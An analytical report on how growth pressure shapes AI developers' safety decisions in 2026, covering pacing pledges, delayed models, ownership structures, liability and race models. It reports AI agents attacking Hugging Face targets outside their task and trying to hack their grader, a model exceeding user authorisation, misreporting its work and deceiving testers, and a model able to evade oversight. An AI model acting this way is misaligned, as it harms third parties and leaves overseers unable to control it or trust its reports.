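Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company had given in to commercial pressure. His explanation concerns competition, which Anthropic would have faced even with no debts and patient shareholders. The company also had a technical reason, since its 2023 policy relied on tests to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and by 2026 the results were often ambiguous.

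Both explanations are plausible, but a promise to pause matters only when a company would lose money by pausing. Anthropic weakened its promise as its models became more capable and its business more valuable, when keeping the promise was most likely to lose it money.

### Warnings and share filings in the same fortnight

Around the beginning of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower AI development while trying to grow faster. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes a fortnight in which each company published warnings that frontier AI was advancing too fast for regulators, released its most powerful model so far, made free offers to attract developers, and filed confidentially to list its shares.

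A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, though this looks hypocritical. According to Stephen Downes's commentary on Amodei's first essay about slowing down, Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms caught in a race driven by "fear of missing out" are in the same position.

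In these two weeks, neither company held back a finished model because of its own warnings. A company that issued warnings only to look responsible would have acted the same way, so this behavior is little evidence of either company's motives.

### What OpenAI held back

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and they tried to hack the system grading them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, reported a second worry, that an upcoming model called Astra might be good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in the company's safety policy.

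Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Kahn (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also stopped evaluating its most capable models for a time and says the decision hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the breach added about 20% in compute overhead. That is a real sacrifice for a company short of compute. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because existing customers were using so much of its capacity.

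But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if it cared only about itself. Its systems had just broken into another company's, and it could expect lawsuits and perhaps prosecutions if that happened again before it understood why. The pause also didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, which came out as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

OpenAI's decision about the next version was more voluntary. On 28 September it confirmed that it had abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do more complex work without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* found that the model had also deceived people more often in tests. OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin, and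 the company has used past conferences to show programmers new products, as Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) noted.

OpenAI's revenue then stalled, leaving it roughly $1 billion a month below its target. If GPT-6.1 would have closed that gap, the decision not to release it cost OpenAI that much in revenue. The actual cost was probably much lower, because the stall seems to have had other causes, including the poor reception of a later model, GPT-6.2.

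There are several other explanations for why OpenAI gave up the model:

- OpenAI already had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra that month and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
- The faults would have annoyed customers. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so OpenAI might have lost business by selling it.
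- AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported the two events together.

The customers' interest seems the most important of these. Growth and safety conflicted less over GPT-6.1 than they would over a model that served customers perfectly and endangered only other people. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, despite its warning that the model could sometimes evade human oversight.

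### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

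Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. Google showed no sign of waiting. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had said that its own models' help with AI research led to a leap in the latest Gemini, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

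The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits, so the company will know more in January than it did in November and will lose much less than six weeks of progress. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks can matter a great deal to a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

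The delay also costs Anthropic less than it seems to. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay leaves all of the company's current models on sale. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than they can get, so the company could rent them some of the chips it had set aside for pretraining. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and was about to spend its compute on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training schedule. Another reader thought an employee would expose a false claim this prominent.

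Three other changes at Anthropic seem to be bigger sacrifices. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters for catching misuse improved, which delayed some launches. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security over several months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop later ones.

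Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more than the six-week delay. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's business plan depends on this automation, the wait is a real sacrifice. But Amodei describes it as an experiment, and Anthropic can drop it.

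### What the companies say about commercial pressure

Amodei has written more openly about commercial pressure than most chief executives. In the first of the two essays, from September, he says Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". He offers to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but says limits on the pace of progress require other companies to take part. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He is therefore asking mainly for a slowdown that would leave Anthropic's competitive position unchanged.

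In the November essay, Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" but describes a way for competition to push companies to improve safety instead. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He admits that a leading company has more influence on its rivals but also makes the whole field move faster.

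There is some support for his theory. On the day the first essay appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would accept independent evaluators too, in a reply that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. However, promising access is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a product. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies similar to Anthropic's, but adds that similar companies under similar pressure from regulators might have written similar policies anyway.

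Anthropic was more cautious in its filing to investors. According to Mowshowitz, it said that it would bring in the evaluators but would not slow down by itself, because the rest had to apply across the industry. He also thinks the filing played down the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Because investors can sue over misleading statements in a filing, it is a better guide than an essay to what Anthropic was prepared to be held to. Yet five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced the six-week delay. Either it went further than it had told investors it would, or it didn't consider six weeks a significant slowdown.

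The two companies also differed over when to list their shares. In an interview published on the same day as Amodei's first essay, Altman said that listing OpenAI now would be "ill-advised" and put it off until at least 2027. He also said that the industry should slow down to give society time to adapt. In *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, Randall (2026) took his comments as a sign that safety concerns were starting to change business plans.

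A developer that expects to delay products has a reason to stay private, because private companies don't face analysts' quarterly forecasts. But OpenAI's losses gave it another reason, since they would have made its shares harder to sell. The stall in its revenue began after Altman's September remarks, so it can't explain them.

Anthropic went ahead with its listing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to wait. Anthropic could reply that the $81 billion it raised lets it afford more delays. That reply is less convincing because Anthropic took on $517 billion in compute commitments in the 11 months to August 2026, according to a report that Randall cites.

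### How customers and investors reacted

Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the two companies' pledges to slow down had unsettled some start-ups that pay for their models. A start-up may be counting on a better model to deliver the improved product it has promised its own customers next year. Customers who can leave at short notice could punish a slow developer sooner than shareholders could. But unease is weak evidence that they would leave, especially when the best alternative comes from another company that has promised to slow down.

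Investors reacted badly to the idea of a general slowdown. Shares in AI-related companies around the world fell on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by Randall, doubted that investors would mind unless the companies were serious about slowing down, in which case the companies would stop buying compute, training models and planning to go public.

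When Anthropic actually delayed a model, its shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to Ortutay. One reason for the difference may be that a general slowdown would hurt the companies that sell chips and data centres, while a short delay at one developer hardly affects them. The rise also came only 11 days after Anthropic's listing, when prices tend to move a lot, so it doesn't show that investors reward caution.

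### Sincere, good for sales, or cheap?

The evidence that the companies' leaders are sincere is better than many of their critics allow. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that this had "real commercial consequences". If Claude could have become as popular as ChatGPT did, no developer has given up more for safety. However, this account of the delay is Amodei's own, and nobody knows how many people would have used Claude.

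A company that is sincere about safety may still refuse to leave the AI race. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines that Anthropic believes a good outcome is 80% likely if it builds the most powerful AI first and 60% likely if someone else does. In that case, dropping out would lower the chance of a good outcome.

The same numbers can show when a delay is worthwhile. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, and a delay would lower it to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome is 70% without the delay. With it, the chance is

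0.45 × (80% + x) + 0.55 × 60% = 69% + 0.45x

where x is the improvement in safety that Anthropic achieves in the extra time. The delay is worth it if x is more than about 2.2 percentage points. A company that thinks like this will accept delays that cost it little of its lead and reject most of the others. The weakness of the argument is that anyone who trusts themselves more than their rivals can use it to justify continuing, and the leaders of every developer probably do.

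Others think the warnings are good for sales. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and thinks slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may no longer be the best sales pitch. Fortune (2026), without accusing Amodei of insincerity, wrote that the remedies he recommended in an earlier essay, such as the written constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, also distinguish Anthropic's products from its competitors'.

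A reputation for safety helps Anthropic recruit, as Amodei's story about job candidates shows. It may also help OpenAI and Anthropic keep their staff. In the week before the September essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%.

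Some evidence suggests that AI companies' warnings about risk are not mainly advertising. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing for its share sale mentioned existential risk only briefly, although a company using the warnings as advertising would be expected to emphasize them to investors. The warnings also worry customers, which advertising normally tries to avoid. Marketing explains the companies' general statements better than it explains a cancelled product or the transfer of senior researchers.

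The explanation that fits the most cases is that developers restrain themselves when doing so does little harm to their growth. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 when it had just launched three other models. Anthropic delayed pretraining after its share sale, while its current models were still selling. Both companies had just finished a quarter in which revenue grew by about half. When restraint threatened growth more, as with a binding promise to pause or the flagship models of June, they put growth first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic as sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes not, and at other times being forced into its decision.

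The leaders may still be sincere, since people who care about two things usually give up a little of one for a lot of the other. But this does suggest that growth pressure determines how much their concern leads them to do for safety. OpenAI will face a harder choice if another model fails its safety tests while revenue is still flat. If it holds that model back too, its restraint will be difficult to dismiss as a minor sacrifice.

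### Why public decisions are a biased sample

Outsiders hear about only a small part of what developers decide. They are more likely to hear that a company delayed a model for safety than that it cut a week from its testing, because companies have good reason to announce delays and say nothing about shortened tests. If no accident follows, the public may never find out that testing was cut.

The public record can overstate how often AI developers choose safety over growth. Suppose a developer faces 100 conflicts between the two and chooses safety in 20. It announces 10 of those 20 decisions, while leaks and accidents reveal 8 of the 80 in which it chose growth. The developer would then have chosen safety in 10 of the 18 publicly known cases, or 56%, when the true figure is 20%.

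The bias can also go the other way. Reporters are drawn to accidents, not to models that cause no trouble because the company tested them for an extra month. Some decisions to hold back become public late or by chance. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had abandoned GPT-6.1 until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and Anthropic's customers couldn't have known that some launches were late for safety reasons until Amodei mentioned it. Without knowing how many decisions of each kind stay secret, nobody can correct for the bias or even be sure of its direction.

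The known cases are also too similar to count as independent evidence. Three of the decisions to hold back came within about four months, after the attack on Hugging Face had frightened the industry, so they may reflect a reaction to that attack more than a settled policy. All the known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers that talk most about safety and attract the most reporters. Google, Meta and xAI must have faced similar choices in 2025 and 2026, but much less is known about what they decided.

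## Can ownership, law or common rules weaken the pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly held back when they had little to lose by it, so many proposals try to reduce what a developer loses by holding back or increase what it loses by being careless. Growth pressure on a developer comes from shareholders who have paid for growth, from compute bills sized for a bigger business, and from rivals. Ownership rules can protect managers from shareholders. Liability and safety standards make a developer take account of harm to outsiders, which it could otherwise ignore even without pressure to grow. Only a common limit on speed or risk that binds every frontier developer at once stops rivals from taking customers while one developer delays. None of these remedies pays for compute that a company has already agreed to buy.

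### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The directors must also consider the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

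The public benefit corporation form lets directors give up profit but does little to make them. Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware courts accept almost any balance between profit and other goals if the directors are informed and have no personal stake in the outcome. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so a pensioner who loses money to a fraudster using Claude can't. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less.

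The rules on who elects the directors matter more. Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on matters put to shareholders generally | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
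| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. Their shares carry no general vote, so they can't block a merger or approve a budget themselves, but they can replace most of the directors who make those decisions. The founders' 50.1% lets them choose the remaining directors and outvote all other shareholders combined.

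### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025, OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation. Its original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. At the time of the change, the foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest.

Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. This rule is stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. A safety committee of the foundation can require the company to reduce risks, even by stopping a release, but the committee must first recognise the danger. At the start, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

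The foundation gains from growth in a way that Anthropic's trustees don't. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and it will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It plans to spend the money on charitable work, so its directors could believe that faster growth at OpenAI does more good, even though none of them profits personally from its shares.

### Who has a reason to refuse growth?

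Anthropic's trustees have the least to gain from growth. But they rely on managers for much of what they know about the models, and replacing directors is a drastic response to a disagreement over one release date. They might also favour growth if they think the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead.

The founders have more power, and their interests are more mixed. Their special shares pay nothing, but they also own ordinary shares that become more valuable as the company grows. Investors can't dismiss them for choosing safety over growth, or the reverse, so the arrangement depends on the founders' judgement.

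The best objection to relying on ownership is that a board may be unable to use its legal powers in a real conflict. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it agreed to his return within days because the employees could leave for Microsoft. Employees and investors would probably accept a delay of a few weeks to a model much more readily than the dismissal of a popular chief executive. But a board that refused growth for two years might lose many of its researchers.

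A board can refuse growth most easily before the company signs a compute contract. Anthropic's compute costs were equal to about 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, each $100 billion of compute that the directors turn down reduces the revenue the company needs by about $135 billion. After the company signs, neither its trustees nor its founders can cancel the bill.

### Why bankruptcy limits liability

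Liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes to others. Fault-based liability applies only if the developer failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies however careful it was.

The difference matters for growth because fault-based liability encourages people to do a risky activity carefully but not to do less of it, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980. Suppose a developer has taken all reasonable care, but a release still carries a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. If the release would earn the developer $4 billion and benefit customers by another $2 billion, the expected harm of $10 billion exceeds the total gain of $6 billion. Under a fault rule, the developer would release it anyway because it would owe nothing for the harm.

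Strict liability would stop this release, but it can also stop releases that do more good than harm. That is why Choi and colleagues' condition sets liability below the full harm when customers gain. Under either rule, shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. The developer in the earlier example faced $100 billion of a possible $1,000 billion loss. If a new law makes it liable for the full loss but the company is worth $200 billion, it will act as though it can lose at most $200 billion.

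Growth makes liability a better deterrent but a poor way to compensate victims. Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion at its price on 4 December, so its shareholders had a great deal to lose. But most of that value reflects hopes for future growth, which a disaster caused by Claude would probably destroy. Victims would have to collect from what was left, mainly the company's roughly $210 billion in cash and anything it could sell. Suppliers owed money under compute contracts would also claim part of it.

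The cap matters most for a catastrophe, and if one killed everybody, nobody would be left to sue. Liability is more useful for smaller harms whose cause a court can trace, such as damage done by a badly supervised AI agent. Amodei writes, in passages Mowshowitz quotes from the November essay, that AI regulation should not weaken existing liability. He favours fault-based liability, with no exemption for companies that comply with AI regulations, but doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

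### Insurance, standards and subsidies

If the law required developers to carry insurance, they would pay part of the cost of a future disaster now. Suppose a developer must carry $50 billion of cover and has a 2% chance of an accident that year. An insurer would charge at least $1 billion. If better safeguards cut the chance to 1%, the developer could save $500 million a year, which a manager under pressure to meet a profit forecast would notice. The study of injuries near profit targets gives this some support, because injuries rose more at companies whose claims had less effect on their premiums.

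AI catastrophes are hard to insure because insurers have no past cases from which to set a price, and a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt them. Insurance for nuclear accidents is also limited. American reactor operators buy private cover and promise to contribute to a shared fund after any serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, roughly a tenth of what the Fukushima accident in Japan has cost. But the shared fund also gives operators a reason to watch each other, because an accident at one plant costs them all money.

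A safety standard requires precautions before anybody is hurt, so it applies even to a company with nothing left to lose. Tsoy's model implies that a standard for the provider makes the final product safer only if it requires more than customers would have done themselves. A subsidy lowers the price of safety work and lets the company decide how much to do.

The earlier example of the developer that bears a tenth of the harm makes it possible to compare these remedies. In the last column, each dollar of safety work also delays growth worth a dollar to the company:

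| Remedy | Chance of an accident without growth pressure | With growth pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% |
| Full liability for a company worth $200 billion | 1% | 2% |
| Government pays half the cost of safety work | 1% | 3% |
| Standard that requires $7.8 billion of safety work | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Growth pressure weakens the subsidy most, because the government pays half the direct cost but doesn't pay for the delay. The standard gives the same result in both columns because the company no longer chooses how much to spend.

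The standard does best here partly because the example assumes the regulator knows that $7.8 billion is the right amount and can tell useful safety work from useless work. Real regulators know less about AI models than developers do, and the models change quickly. A rule that requires developers to show test results may go out of date more slowly than one that lists particular safeguards, but somebody has to design good tests. Standards have worked where regulators could design them, as in the drug industry.

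### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic announced its training delay, Amodei proposed principles for a US law on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
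2. Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined process.
3. Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, roughly the access that employees have.
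4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
5. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The first and third principles would let outsiders know what developers are doing. The second would let the government stop a particular model. Only the fourth and fifth deal directly with racing, because they limit how far a developer can get ahead by moving faster.

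Amodei argues that voluntary action by companies can't protect the public, since a single unsafe company could endanger people even if all the others operate safely. He thinks any federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to demand more. In 2025 he opposed an attempt to stop states from regulating AI that would have put no federal rules in place of theirs. Mowshowitz would let federal law override state law on frontier safety only in the narrow areas the federal law covers.

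It is uncertain whether Congress can pass a law regulating AI. Democrats will control both houses from January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that they would try to regulate AI but that President Trump's administration would veto the legislation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might cooperate because they had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

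### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and five AI developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both describe it as voluntary, and the second also reports the phrase "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of protection:

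- internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it doesn't require companies to publish the audits, as Gan points out. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories left open whether governments should later turn the four layers into law.

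In Gan's race model, the accord doesn't slow developers, because each can still choose how much compute goes to capability research and getting ahead is worth as much as before. Audits could still lower the risk if they led to more or better safety work, but developers would respond by racing faster. For example, if safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the chance falls only to 66%.

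This result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. A developer chooses only its research share, which the accord doesn't restrict. Gan doesn't include an auditor who finds that an AI system is dangerous and persuades the board committee to hold it back. Such a committee could slow a company down without any rule on speed, although its rivals would still be free to continue.

A promise by one company to slow down helps much less than a common rule. Gan compares what happens when one of three developers limits its research share and when all three do, starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe:

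| Limit on research share | Chance if one developer keeps to it | Chance if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |

In a model with three developers, one that slows down alone achieves between 27% and 30% of what a common rule would. Its own AI system becomes safer, but a catastrophe at either of the other two would still ruin it. A voluntary agreement among all three wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

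The rule can also help without stretching the race to 69 months. In Gan's model, if the delay is limited to a year, the best research share is 7.7% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 47%.

### Can rivals hold each other back?

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and can't respond if one of them cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-seeking firms that can respond, and finds that they can sometimes restrain each other without a government.

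In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The firms can race at top speed or "pace", advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

Suppose that racing at top speed raises a firm's own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 30%, and that safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10% a year. If both slow to the speed of safety knowledge, each firm's profit grows by 5% a year, with no risk of disaster. So if racing carries a constant risk of disaster below 5% a year, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to slow down will last.

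If a firm's rival is certain to race, the firm would give up half of its own 40%, or 20% a year, by pacing, and the rival's progress would hurt it whether or not it paced. It would therefore pace alone only if the risk were above 20% a year.

When the risk is between 5% and 20% a year, each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race if it catches the other racing. The threat works only if a firm can detect that its rival is secretly racing with unreleased models before the rival builds a lead that can't be closed. If the risk is 6% a year and investors require a 15% return, restraint lasts only if each firm learns of the other's advances within about eight months. At 8%, it can last with a delay of up to about two years, because racing is also more dangerous for the firm that cheats.

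Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay, as the paper suggests. The accord's audits could too, but only if the other companies, or somebody they trust, learn the results. If the results stay inside one company, the audit gives its rivals no reason to slow down.

Even with perfect information, the firms might race. In the model's intermediate range, racing is also stable, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Transparency makes restraint possible, but the firms would still need a way to agree on it.

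The model also applies to AI only if the firms agree on how dangerous racing is. If one developer thinks racing carries a 2% yearly risk of disaster and another thinks it carries 10%, the first will want to race regardless of what it can see. The model further assumes that only released technology is dangerous. Even before release, an AI system that a company uses internally could escape the company's control or help build a more dangerous successor.

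### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

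The subscribers' complaint makes economic sense, whatever its chances in court. If four companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers may pay the same price for something worse. Companies could also use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. But similar public statements don't prove that the companies agreed on anything, and OpenAI and Anthropic released major models soon after their warnings.

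American courts already weigh the benefits of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of forbidding the cooperation outright. Gan suggests treating standards for safety and research speed differently from agreements about prices or output. That distinction helps with testing standards but is less clear for research speed, because customers care about how quickly products improve. Gan also notes that the race model includes no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose overall.

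A law would avoid most of this problem. Companies that obey the same legal limit don't need to agree with one another, and American law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government to regulate them. This is a reason to legislate a common rule even if every major developer already supports it.

### Foreign competitors

A US law can bind every American developer, but Chinese developers could use the delay it causes to catch up. Amodei responds that the US can combine strict rules at home with measures to keep China behind: blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stopping Chinese companies from renting American data centres, protecting developers' secrets, and cracking down on distillation (training one model on the output of another).

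Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker models to copy and fewer discoveries to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work. If American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, Chinese developers who don't depend on them would catch up in 12 months. If half of Chinese progress depends on American progress, Chinese developers would slow to three-quarters speed and need 24 months.

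So copying can provide more time, but the lead still shrinks. A long slowdown needs much tighter export controls, a lead that the United States is willing to give up, or an agreement with China. Amodei also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety, and points to a hotline that the two governments set up to report AI incidents, though a hotline is far less than a shared limit on the pace of development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes what is probably the hardest part of such a limit: each side needs to know what the other is doing before it releases anything.

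### The cost of waiting

Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, a delay would lead to deaths that earlier cures would have prevented.

We can roughly estimate how much delaying more capable AI by a year would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives on average. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million additional deaths. To outweigh them, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The required reduction rises to more than 30 points if the catastrophe would kill 100 million people.

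In Gan's model, a common rule with a one-year limit lowers the chance by 28 percentage points, which is easily enough in the first case and slightly too little in the second. Gan's figures illustrate a scenario and don't predict the real risk, so they aren't enough to decide whether to wait. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely or a delay would achieve little can reasonably oppose a slowdown, even with no stake in an AI company.

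The benefits lost to a rule also depend on what it slows. A rule that limits only the training of more capable models delays fewer benefits in its first year than one that also restricts the use of current models. For example, medical researchers can keep using Anthropic's existing models during its training delay.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf shares Amodei's worry about a commercial race to the bottom but objects to companies designing the rules. He argues that Amodei's proposals all help Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. He also argues that Anthropic can change its mind about the proposals whenever they become inconvenient.

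His main example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the staff they work beside will eventually apply for a job there. If the company or its investors pay evaluators well, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop fraud at its client Enron.

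Part of this objection no longer applies. Karpf wrote in September, and in November Amodei called for mandatory testing, legally required evaluators and a government with the power to block models. METR's policy of not charging developers for evaluations addresses one of Karpf's concerns about money, but not the attraction of a better-paid job. Public funding could also help. An AI regulator could pay its examiners from fees charged to the firms it regulates, as one of America's main bank regulators does.

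Karpf's point about who writes the rules is still valid. Lawmakers need developers' advice because developers know the most about frontier models, but a developer can benefit from a rule that is expensive for smaller companies to follow. That is a reason for experts who don't work for developers to draft the tests and choose the limits, but not to reject a good rule because Anthropic supports it.

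Those experts would first have to decide what to limit. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers in a country or group of countries can build AI above a stated level of capability.

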